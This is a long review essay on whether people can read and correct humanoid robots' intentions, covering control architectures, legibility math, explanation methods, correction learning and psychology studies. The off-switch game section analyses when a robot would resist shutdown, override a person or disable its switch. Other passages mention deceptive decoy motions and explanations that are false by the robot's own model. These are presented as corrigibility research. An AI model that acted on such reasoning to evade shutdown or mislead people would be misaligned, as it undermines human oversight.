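# Can People Read and Manage a Humanoid Robot's Intentions?

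## What a humanoid's intention is, and what reading and managing it would mean

A humanoid robot has roughly the body plan of a person. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) counts a machine as a full humanoid if it has a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms that can work together, hands that can handle objects and two legs that walk. Companies now build these robots for factories and homes, and many run on neural networks that take instructions in ordinary language.

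Anyone who shares a room with a humanoid robot wants to know what it is about to do and whether they can change that. Both questions concern the robot's intention, which here means the goal, plan or next action that governs its behaviour, whether or not anything in the robot states it. In everyday use the word implies a mind, but this definition makes no claim that the robot is conscious. If a screen on the robot's chest shows "tidying up", but the robot would make the same movements whatever the screen showed, then the text is not its intention because it doesn't govern the behaviour.

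### One command, from words to motors

Suppose a humanoid's owner tells it to "clear the table". The table has two dirty plates, a bowl and a full cup of coffee on it. The owner has not finished the coffee and wants the cup left alone, but the instruction does not mention the cup.

The command usually goes first to a planner. This is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, which plans the steps of a task and leaves the movement to other software. For the table, the output might be a list: first plate to the sink, second plate, bowl, cup. If the robot displayed the list, the owner could read it unaided and would immediately object to the fourth line.

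Some planners produce no such list for the layer below. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the planner in Gemini Robotics 1.5 passed on each step as an instruction in natural language. The planner in Helix 02, the control system of the humanoid maker Figure, passes on what Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls "semantic latents", which are lists of numbers that the next network can use but a person cannot read. Even a readable plan may be a poor guide to how far the robot has got. When Hansen and Xu had their planner sort video frames into five levels of task progress, it chose the right level 57.4% of the time. Chance would give about 20% if the levels were equally common, and a wrong answer may be off by only one level, but a display reading "step three of four" would show the same errors.

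*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) defines a vision-language-action model, or VLA, as a model that converts vision and language input into motor control. Engineers typically build one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of tasks until it outputs movements. A VLA is a kind of *policy*, which is roboticists' word for any function that maps what a robot senses to what it does.

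A VLA outputs movement in short runs called chunks. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a set-up on a Unitree G1 humanoid in which each chunk covers 1.6 seconds and contains target angles for the arms and hands, walking velocities and a heading. Someone who had those numbers and could plot them would know where the hand should be a second and a half from now, but not whether the robot was taking a cup to the sink or to the other end of the table, because the chunk ends too soon. If the policy has a longer-term goal, it is in the network's activations, the numbers computed between image and movement, and finding it takes special measurement.

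Chunks also delay correction. The policy in *CLIFT* replans only after the robot finishes the current chunk. If the owner says "not the cup" just after a chunk begins, up to 1.6 seconds could pass before the words affect what the robot does, unless something outside the policy interrupts the chunk.

A humanoid with legs needs one more layer, a whole-body controller, which is a fast, lower-level program that keeps the robot balanced while it carries out the commanded movements. In Helix 02, Figure uses a network of 10 million parameters that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, while the layer above it sets targets 200 times a second. In *VioLA* (Albaba, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2026), the policy for a G1 instead outputs 128 numbers per step, half for the body's motion and half for the hands', and pretrained controllers turn these into joint and finger commands 50 times a second.

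By this stage the intention has become a trajectory of the joints. A person can see it only as it happens, and some of the movement has nothing to do with the cup. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes a family of controllers that follow a strict order of priority. They first satisfy balance, feasible contacts and motor limits, then position the hand with whatever freedom remains. An arm that swings outward may therefore be reaching for something or keeping the robot upright.

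A safety layer can override all of this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a preprint, proposes a reference architecture with a separate event monitor beside the other layers. The monitor tracks the user, the robot's body and the room at a high rate, and under preset rules it can slow or stop the motion without waiting for the planner. Google DeepMind gives part of this job to the planner. Hansen and Xu report that the planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Anyone could read a rule that short, but it only protects people and wouldn't keep the robot from taking a cup of coffee. If the owner steps up to the table, the robot stops, but when she steps back, satisfied, it continues and takes the cup.

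Sometimes a person controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Hansen and Xu also tested their planner with teleoperation, and Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* mentions a high-profile demonstration of Tesla's Optimus humanoid that relied on teleoperators. The operator then decides the next action, so no readout of the robot's software would contain it.

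### When goals were explicit variables

Some older robots kept their goals in a form that an engineer could look up. One was QRIO, Sony's small entertainment humanoid of the 2000s. In *Biasing Behavioral Activation with Intent*, Ulam and Arkin gave it an "intentional bus", a component that carried goals from a planner down to the robot's automatic behaviours.

QRIO had a stock of behaviours such as searching, approaching, kicking and greeting. Each had an activation level, which depended on internal drives (for rest or interaction, say) and on what the robot sensed. The behaviour with the highest level ran, if the parts of the body it needed were free. The planner influenced this contest with lines such as `NOT Present(PinkBall) SEARCH(PINKBALL#1) 101`. In words: while no pink ball is in view, search for one, with priority 101. The bus converted the priority *m* into a boost *b* for the behaviour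 in question:

*b* = *m* × (sum of all activation levels) / 100

With *m* above 100, the boost alone is larger than the sum of all the activation levels, so the planned behaviour must win. Below 100 it can lose. Suppose approaching the ball has an activation of 10, greeting has 90 and everything else has zero. With *m* at 101, approaching rises to 111 and beats greeting. With *m* at 75, it rises only to 85, and the robot greets instead.

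Ulam and Arkin tried both values on the robot. While QRIO was carrying out a plan to find and kick a pink ball, the operator called out to it and held up a green ball, the cue for greeting. With the value at 101, QRIO carried on and kicked the pink ball. At 75, it stopped, greeted the operator, sat down, got up again and then finished the plan. These demonstrations did not test what an onlooker understood. But an engineer with the plan could read the goal and tell from this value whether a person was likely to be able to distract the robot. The engineer could also make the robot easier or harder to distract by changing the value. I know of no line in a VLA that can be read and changed in this way.

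QRIO was not fully transparent either, because learning made its goals harder to look up. Ulam and Arkin designed the bus so that once the robot had learned a routine, the planner would send a single trigger and the lower layer would run the remaining steps, with no explicit plan line for each.

A variable in memory does not help someone who cannot see it, and the person holding the green ball could not see the 101. Breazeal, Brooks and colleagues (2004), in *Humanoid Robots as Cooperative Partners for People*, complained that robots often did not display their goals and intentions "in ways easily accessible to us", and that robots were equally unaware of people's goals. They proposed communication in both directions, and pursued it with an expressive humanoid named Leonardo. A robot learning a task should show its understanding after each step, so that the teacher can confirm or correct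 it before a mistake affects several more steps. In current humanoids, a planner that produces fluent sentences makes it easy to display intentions, but it is now much harder to check that the sentences match what drives the arm.

### Two tests a person or a robot can fail

*Reading* an intention means predicting correctly what the robot will do, including what it would do if the scene or the instruction changed. For the cup, one could pause the scene as the hand starts to move and ask the owner what the robot will do next, then what it would do if the cup were empty or if she had said "clear the plates". Her answers are right if they match the robot's behaviour in each case, regardless of how confident she is or whether an explanation satisfies her. The variations matter because anyone can predict the path of an arm that is already halfway to a cup.

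An observer needs to know more than the instruction to pass. The robot that Albaba and colleagues built succeeded in 31 of 35 manipulation trials (88.6%), five on each of seven tasks, without task-specific training. An observer who always predicted "it will do what I told it" would have been wrong about the other four. "Clear the table" adds a further difficulty because it doesn't say what to do with the cup.

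*Managing* an intention means intervening so that the robot's behaviour changes in the intended direction, in time, and without new harm. An intervention fails if the robot responds to "leave the cup" by putting down a plate, if it stops correctly but only after the coffee has tipped, or if it lets go at once when the cup is already over the carpet. A count of "commands obeyed" could miss the last two failures.

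*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a similar scene, in which the user interrupts a grasp with "Not the red cup, the blue one." The monitor interrupts the planner, which requests that the grasp pause or end. According to the preprint, this request is not enough, and the software must confirm that the old movement has stopped and that the body is in a suitable holding state before any conflicting movement begins. The preprint separates four questions for checking any action: whether the system accepted the request, whether execution ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the user's intent is satisfied. These questions also apply to corrections. If a robot replies "OK, leaving the cup," it has answered at most the first. Because the scene illustrates the architecture and is not an experiment, it shows what a good correction would require but not how often robots manage one.

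Timing depends partly on where the software runs. Google DeepMind's newest robot model runs on cloud servers, so it processes commands with a delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

A relationship is *bidirectional* when the robot shows its intention and people can change that intention. The two help each other, since an owner who recognises the reach early has more time to speak. Both can happen at once in physical contact. Cardona and colleagues define physical interaction with a humanoid as a two-way exchange of forces, motion and information, and a person with a hand on the robot's forearm can feel where the arm is going and push it elsewhere. But success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. The owner may be able to switch off a robot she doesn't understand, or foresee exactly what a robot will do but have no way to stop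 it. On its product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims that a robot can explain its approach while it acts and that users can redirect it without technical language. Each claim needs to be tested separately.

### Who is looking

The answers also depend on whose reading and managing is at stake. Five kinds of people matter, and their access differs a great deal.

| Observer | What they can typically see | What they can typically do |
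|---|---|---|
| Lay user, who lives or works with the robot and has no training in robotics | Movement, speech, lights, perhaps an app; also knows the instruction and the robot's habits | Speak, push or block the robot, press stop |
| Bystander, such as a guest or a child | Movement and signals, without the instruction or the history | Move away, call out, perhaps press stop; the robot may not accept their commands |
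| Remote operator | Camera images and perhaps the plan, with some delay | Pause the robot or take over its movements |
| Engineer | Plans, logs, vectors and activations, often after the event | Change the model, the rules or the controller |
| Inspector, such as a safety assessor or accident investigator | The maker's records, and tests staged for the purpose | Demand changes or keep the robot out of use |

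In the cup example, the owner knows that she wants the coffee, but she sees only the robot's arm. An engineer might find a representation of the cup in the robot's activations, but wouldn't know that anybody wants it left alone and probably isn't in the house. A method that lets engineers decode a goal therefore does little for the owner until someone turns its output into a signal she can understand in the second or two that the reach lasts. Inspectors can work slowly, but they depend on what the maker chose to record.

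### Evidence from arms and cars

Few studies of these questions use a humanoid that walks. Much of the evidence comes from robot arms on fixed bases, driving systems and simulation. Liu and colleagues distinguish several kinds of partial humanoid, including upper bodies on a fixed stand, wheeled bases with arms, and walking robots without dexterous hands. They recommend that researchers name the class they used and state the limits of generalising to a full humanoid. This caution should apply even more to studies that use a single arm.

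The best reason to expect some transfer is that the software overlaps. Parada describes one VLA that controls both full humanoids and two-armed robots. If researchers find that such a model represents its goal in a certain way when it controls a pair of arms, it is reasonable to look for the same representation when it also controls legs. Researchers would still need to check, because the humanoid adds a controller between the model and the motors.

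I expect results from robot arms to fail for humanoids mainly because of the body. As Figure points out, lifting something changes a humanoid's balance, and a step changes what it can reach. An arm on a bench can often stop by holding its joints still, but a humanoid in mid-step with a full cup has to keep balancing, so somebody must design and test a movement that stops it safely. Liu and colleagues also argue that human-like looks and motion lead people to attribute intent and understanding to a machine. If so, a lay user may read more into the turn of a humanoid's head than into the same camera movement on an arm, and so may be wrong more often.

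Cars are less like humanoids in most respects. They travel in lanes, follow rules that other road users know, and have indicators. Someone guessing where a humanoid's hand will go at a kitchen table has no such help. But an abrupt stop can itself cause harm, whether by a car at speed or a walking humanoid. Driving research may therefore be more useful for managing a humanoid than for reading one.

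## Formal models of readable goals and accepted correction

Roboticists have modeled mathematically how a person infers a robot's goal by watching it, and how a robot infers what it means for its task when a person pushes it or reaches for its off switch. They developed most of these models on robot arms, wheeled robots and simulated points, before neural network policies controlled humanoids. The models therefore describe the conditions under which reading and correction would work, but don't show how well any current humanoid meets them.

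### Inferring a goal from half a movement

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished *legibility* from *predictability*, which are easy to confuse. Legibility is how early and how confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from its movement. Predictability is how closely the movement matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

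Both definitions assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let C be the cost that the observer assigns to a path, such as the path's length. She gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), so she expects the lowest-cost path most.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use Bayes' rule to derive the observer's inference from this. The probability of a goal G, given the path so far, is proportional to the prior probability P(G) times the probability of seeing that path if G were the goal. To find the second factor, they weight every path from the start S to G by exp(−C) and calculate the share of the total weight belonging to paths that begin with the movement seen so far.

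That calculation involves sums over infinitely many paths, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest path, times a constant (Laplace's method). Let V_G(Q) be the least cost of reaching G from the hand's current position Q, and V_G(S) the least cost of reaching it from the start. The result is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Dividing by the total over all candidate goals makes the probabilities add up to one. A goal becomes more probable as the remaining cost of reaching it shrinks. The cost already incurred is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the formula depends on the hand's current position regardless of the path it took there.

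### Two cups on a table

Suppose the robot is reaching for an empty cup on the left, with the owner's coffee on the right. On an overhead map in metres, the hand starts at (0, 0), the empty cup is at (−0.3, 1) and the coffee is at (0.3, 1). Movement costs 10 per metre, and the owner initially thinks the two goals are equally likely. Both cups are 1.044 metres from the start, so V_G(S) is 10.44 for both and makes no difference.

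Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (−0.15, 0.5). The empty cup is then 0.522 metres away and the coffee 0.673, which gives remaining costs of 5.22 and 6.73. The probability that the hand is reaching for the empty cup is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.51)), or 0.82. If the hand instead goes through (−0.3, 0.5), the remaining costs at that point are 5.00 and 7.81, and the probability is 0.94. This path is 1.083 metres long, about 4% longer than the straight one.

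| Distance forward | Probability of the empty cup, straight path | Probability of the empty cup, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 m | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Dragan and Srinivasa turn such a series into one score by averaging the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

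They suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration. At a steady forward speed, the straight path scores about 0.70 and the detour 0.78.

The predictability score is exp(−C). The detour's C is 0.39 higher than the straight path's, so its predictability is exp(−0.39), or 68%, of the straight path's. The two properties conflict because, for the first part of the reach, an efficient path to one cup is also a nearly efficient path to the other. The robot can only show which cup it is reaching for by moving in a way that the owner would not have expected.

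The exaggeration can go too far. If the hand swung out to (−1, 0.5), the formula would give the empty cup a probability of 0.995, although the whole path would be almost twice as long as necessary. A real owner might well conclude that the robot had broken down or was reaching for something else. The formula can't account for this doubt, because the wasted movement cancels out and it includes only the two cups as goals. For a cost based on squared speed, Dragan and Srinivasa prove that maximising legibility can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore add a limit, C ≤ β, and rely on the legibility score only within it. In their online study, viewers more often believed that a very exaggerated movement was heading for neither goal.

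The most legible path also depends on the layout of the scene. With three cups in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since leaning to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the optimised path could pass closer to an obstacle than the observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. A designer would need to set a separate safety limit on how close the path can come, especially if the obstacle were a person.

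### What the robot must know about the observer

The figures for the cups depend on numbers I made up, which a real robot would have to estimate. If the owner knows this robot usually goes for the coffee, and starts with a probability of only 0.2 for the empty cup, her probability rises to 0.53 halfway along the straight path and 0.81 on the detour. If she is less confident that the robot will move efficiently, so that the penalty per metre is 2 instead of 10, the original 0.82 and 0.94 fall to 0.57 and 0.64.

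It is hard to find a cost function that matches how people expect a robot to move. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, would reach for one of two objects, all five imagined different movements for different reasons. One thought its hand was too big to pass the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. *SLOT-V* (2022) criticises writing observer models by hand and proposes learning them from data. This seems the right direction, but a model learned from one group of people could still be wrong about a particular owner.

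The cost function is more complicated for a humanoid because its whole body moves. Suppose that halfway along the straight path, the robot's arm sways 10 centimetres to the right to keep its balance. An observer who considers only the hand's distance from each cup would lower the probability she assigns to the intended cup from 0.82 to 0.63. Someone used to the robot might discount the sway, but then the robot's model of her would need to include her familiarity with how it moves.

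The fixed list of goals is a more serious limitation. If the robot took the detour to wipe the table beyond the empty cup, the formula would still assign 0.94 to the cup. Adding "something else" to the list would help only if somebody could say what path a robot with that goal would take. Researchers also assume a fixed list of goals when robots read people. In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022) have a simulated domestic robot pick a person's intention from a known list, and they assume that the person acts rationally.

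Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a version in which the observer sees only part of what the robot does, and the robot tries to narrow its possible goals, from her point of view, to a chosen number or fewer. This version would suit a guest whose view of the table is blocked.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers several observers at once, and also covers motion meant to mislead. A planner can maximise the probability that an observer would assign to a decoy, so that the hand moves towards the wrong object before it curves to the right one. A designer could use the same observer model to help the owner or to mislead her.

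Planning a whole path in advance also works poorly when a person may interrupt. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) therefore scores single actions, in a setting where a robot helps a user who is steering it. The score compares how likely the robot's action would be if the user were pursuing the goal the robot has inferred with how likely it would be under the most easily confused alternative. A positive score means the action points to the inferred goal, and a negative score means it is more typical of the alternative. The robot's movement thus shows the user which goal it has inferred, so she can correct a wrong guess early. The method formalizes this bidirectional exchange, but it still requires a list of goals.

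*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses the original score's formula to measure legibility, with path length as the cost and T − t as the weight.

### Explaining only the differences

An owner may know the robot's goal but not see why it does something odd on the way there, and a clear reach doesn't help with that. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a mismatch between two models of the task, the robot's and the person's. Each model contains a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with their costs, requirements and effects. The robot's plan has the lowest total cost in its own model. If it doesn't have the lowest cost in the person's model, she will want an explanation.

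In this framework, an explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, each consistent with the robot's model. It is complete if the robot's plan becomes optimal in the changed model. The robot should look for the smallest complete explanation, so that it doesn't have to describe its whole model.

One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. When told to move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot could topple sees tucking the arm as pointless. A one-line explanation that the robot must tuck its arm before moving clears up the confusion.

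The short explanation can fail, however, if the person learns more about the robot. Suppose they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The plan now looks wrong again because it seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation that no further true fact about the robot's model can undo. For Fetch, this explanation states that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

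They tested the method on standard planning problems, simulating people's models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's. In problems with ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanations needed one to three changes, and the stronger kind needed one to five. But the search slowed as the number of differences grew. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with ten. They offer faster approximations that don't guarantee a complete explanation.

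No real person judged those explanations. The method also assumes that the robot already has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. An empirical follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), notes that accounting for a user's thinking and preferences is still hard even with a model of the user. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that several explanations may tie for smallest, and that users value them differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

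The owner whose robot is about to take her coffee thinks its goal is a table without dirty dishes, but in the robot's model the goal is an empty table. Reconciliation would produce the explanation "the goal includes moving the cup". She would then fully understand the plan and still object to it. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the person may negotiate a change to the robot's model instead, but their algorithms change only the person's. They also point out that if designers dropped the rule that every change must agree with the robot's model, a planner could offer explanations that are false according to that model.

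*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the person a more active part by turning her question into a constraint on the planning problem. If she asks "Why not leave the cup where it is?", the planner can solve the problem again with the cup fixed in place and compare the two plans. This looks more promising for the coffee example because her question contains the correction, but the planner would still have to keep the constraint after answering her.

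### A push as evidence

People also correct robots with their hands. Engineers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance: the robot's arm yields a little for safety, then returns to its old path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argue that this wastes information, since people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. In their example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table, and a person presses its hand down. The robot should then keep the mug low for the rest of the task without her holding it there.

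Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height or its distance from a laptop. The robot is given the features but not the weights, θ, that the person has in mind. They assume the person is noisily rational, meaning that she may push in any direction, but the probability of a push rises exponentially with how well its result would score under her true weights. Dragan and colleagues make a similar assumption about an observer, but here the robot interprets the person.

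An exact solution would take too long for a moving robot, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify. They treat the push as if it bent the whole planned path into the one the person wanted, and then update the weights:

new θ = old θ + α · (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets how much the robot learns from each push. Suppose the weight on height starts at zero, α is 5, the planned path has an average height of 0.5 metres and the push implies a path averaging 0.3 metres. The new weight is 5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −1. The negative weight makes higher paths score worse, so the robot replans a lower one. In trials with a seven-jointed arm, people needed less effort to correct a robot that learned this way than one that sprang back to its original path.

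The same rule can make the robot learn a preference the person doesn't have. If she only wanted the mug lower but the push also brought it 0.1 metres closer to her, the weight on distance from her would fall by 0.5, and the robot would start to favour paths near her body. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that people correct robots imprecisely and modify the method to reduce such unintended learning. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for interpreting each push separately. Its method learns from the connections between pushes, which should help when a person makes one rough correction and then refines it.

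In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) infer goals from when a person steps in to correct the robot. They train a model to predict when someone would intervene, given the robot's path and a possible goal, and then apply Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain the actual timing. If the owner lets the robot's hand move past the plates but grabs it just before it reaches the cup, the delay suggests that moving past the plates was fine. Timing improved early guesses about where a correction was leading, but helped little when the robot had to learn a precise constraint. The model's inputs include the 2013 legibility score, since people may intervene because they can't tell where the robot is going.

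All these methods depend on what the robot can represent. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the relevant features for each task. If those features are height, speed and distance from the laptop, no setting of the weights can express "leave the coffee alone because I haven't finished it". When the owner pushes the hand away from her cup, the robot will adjust the weights it has and may conclude that she likes slow movements. Wang and colleagues describe a remedy by Bobu and colleagues, in which the robot learns less from a correction that none of its hypotheses explains well. This prevents some wrong inferences, but the robot still doesn't learn what she meant.

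A push on the arm of a standing humanoid also disturbs its balance, so the whole-body controller must resist part of the force. Someone would have to design a way to separate the part that carries information from the part that threatens a fall.

### When a robot gains by leaving its off switch alone

Unlike a push, which changes how a robot does its task, an off switch ends the task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot that chooses the most valuable action would let a person switch it off. The worry is that a robot built to fetch coffee, even with no instinct for self-preservation, has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

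In their game, the robot is considering an action with value U to the person. She knows U; the robot does not, but it tries to maximise it. The robot can act at once without consulting her, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

If she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Her decision helps the robot in the same way as any free, reliable information.

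People make mistakes, though. Suppose the action is to take the cup. With probability 0.6 the owner has finished, and taking it is worth +10. With probability 0.4 she hasn't, and taking it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she makes the wrong choice at rate e, the value is:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth 6 if the owner never errs and 6 − 10e if the owner errs with probability e. Acting is worth 2, so the robot defers only if e is below 0.4.

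More generally, let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose p is at least one half. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to a person who errs less than 5% of the time. As the paper shows, a robot that is completely sure will defer only to a person who never errs.

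The stakes also matter. If taking an unfinished cup would also flood a laptop, at a value of −100, acting at once is worth −34. The robot's best alternative to waiting is then to switch itself off, and waiting is better only if e is below about 0.13. Above that rate, the robot won't ask, because the risk that the owner would mistakenly let it take an unfinished cup is too high.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice. The probability that the person allows the action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. A β that gives a 40% error rate at stakes of 10 gives about 12% at stakes of 50. The model seems reasonable for someone with time to think, but an owner startled by a moving arm could easily do worse when the stakes are high.

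For a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting over the next best option:

Gain = σ² × (average sensitivity of her choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the robot's best guess)

A robot has more reason to accept correction when it is uncertain about its goal, and less when the person correcting it might be wrong. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child a stop button. A household humanoid would face this problem with visiting children. The same reasoning could also lead it to override a tired or distracted owner, who may be right.

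Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence justifies, even for the sake of safety, chooses worse actions. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A humanoid in a kitchen has a great many, and an owner who had to approve each of them might find it easier to clear the table herself.

The two directions are connected because an owner can only make a good choice if she knows which action the robot is proposing. Take 0.82 and 0.94 from the cup example as the chances that she reads the target correctly halfway through the reach, and suppose that every misreading leads to the wrong choice. Her error rate is then 0.18 or 0.06, and the robot calculates the value of waiting as 4.2 or 5.4. A clearer movement therefore makes her oversight more valuable to the robot.

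Two replies examine the assumption that the person is rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a standard game of incomplete information, in which nature draws the value of the action from a distribution that both players know, and stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person send a signal about her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate them with a machine learning model. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. The paper does not show that uncertainty is enough. It may not be, because in the cup example a robot that is only 60% sure still acts without asking if the owner is wrong half the time.

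The original game also lasts for one decision, and the robot learns what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there were other sources of information, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* suggests studying repeated rounds. Both versions also assume that the robot loses nothing by waiting, which isn't true of a humanoid in mid-step.

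### Policies without an explicit cost

Of these models, the observer model requires the least from the robot's software, because the cost C belongs to the person watching. An engineer can calculate the legibility of any movement, including one from a VLA, without knowing how the network produced it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps both 2013 definitions for movements from diffusion models, which are neural networks that generate a path by gradually removing noise. A legibility score measures how clearly a movement would suggest a goal to the modelled observer, not whether the network has that goal. Some policies seem to replay positions from their training instead of pursuing goals.

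The other models require more of the robot's software. Model reconciliation needs a list of actions with their requirements and effects, which a vision-language planner doesn't normally contain. The rule for learning from pushes needs a weight that represents something like height above the table. A VLA has a vast number of weights, but engineers didn't assign them such meanings. After a push, a VLA receives a new camera image and produces another chunk of movement, which may well take the hand straight back to the cup.

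The off-switch game requires the robot to estimate how much the person values an action and how uncertain that estimate is. A policy trained to imitate recorded movements may contain neither estimate, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to defer. There is also no reason to expect it to resist, because the argument for resistance assumes a robot that maximises some value. An external event monitor can stop such a policy whether or not the policy would defer.

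To get the behaviour that the theorem describes, designers would probably have to add the estimate to the planner. The planner already lists "cup to sink" before the arm moves, so it could attach a probability that the owner wants this step and ask her when the probability is low. The estimate would have to be well calibrated. At 60%, the robot in the example asks any owner who is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the estimate were wrongly set at 99%, the robot would take the cup without asking an owner who is wrong only 2% of the time.

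## Psychological tests of the minds people attribute to humanoids

The observer in the formal models starts with a list of goals the robot might have and a probability for each. Someone meeting a humanoid for the first time has no experience on which to base either. Psychologists have found that people in this position often treat the robot as something that has beliefs and desires. Most of this research examines how people explain a robot's actions, and much less tests whether people can predict those actions, as reading an intention requires.

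### The intentional stance

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) starts from three strategies for predicting behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished. A chemist who predicts a molecule's behaviour from the laws of physics takes the *physical stance*. A driver who expects the brake pedal to slow the car because somebody designed it to takes the *design stance*, and doesn't need to know how brakes work. A person who takes the *intentional stance* treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

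The owner whose robot is clearing the table can quickly predict what it will do next. She reasons that it ought to know about the cup, because it is standing at the table, and that it ought to want the cup gone, because she told it to clear the table. She predicts that it will take the cup, and she is right. Using the design stance would be harder, because she would need to know how the planner turns "clear the table" into steps.

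A person who ascribes beliefs to a robot doesn't have to think that it has a mind. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, on Dennett's account, people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that those beliefs really exist.

### The InStance questionnaire

Marchesi and colleagues built a questionnaire, InStance, to test whether people ever take this stance toward a humanoid. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub, a research humanoid with a face and eyes, as it grasps, points, looks at something or moves its head. Below the photographs are two sentences, one explaining the scene by a mechanical cause, such as calibration, and the other by a mental state, such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider toward the sentence they found more plausible, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 100 (fully mentalistic).

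The 106 Italian-speaking participants averaged 40.7, which leans mechanistic. But the averages for single items ranged from 10 to 78, and people disagreed widely about the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 35 to 42 points on most items. Among the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. Those 27 averaged only 58, and most answers lay near one end of the scale or the other, so they probably chose the mechanical sentence for quite a few scenes. The same person may therefore see iCub as an agent in one scene and as a machine in another.

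The presence of another person may be part of the reason. The published item scores average 54 for the 11 photographed scenes with one person, 35 for the 21 with nobody (or, in one case, only an arm), and 29 for the two with two people. Marchesi and colleagues found that the number of people in a scene did not explain which items participants answered alike, but this does not rule out a difference in the averages. The scenes also differed in what iCub was doing, which may explain the gap instead. If the number of people does affect the scores, an owner alone with her robot is in the situation that most encourages the intentional stance.

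The overall average is not very informative by itself. Marchesi and colleagues show that it differs from 0, but an average of 0 would have required every participant to push every slider to the mechanical end. The study also had no human comparison. When the researchers tried one, participants found it strange to consider mechanical explanations of a person's behaviour.

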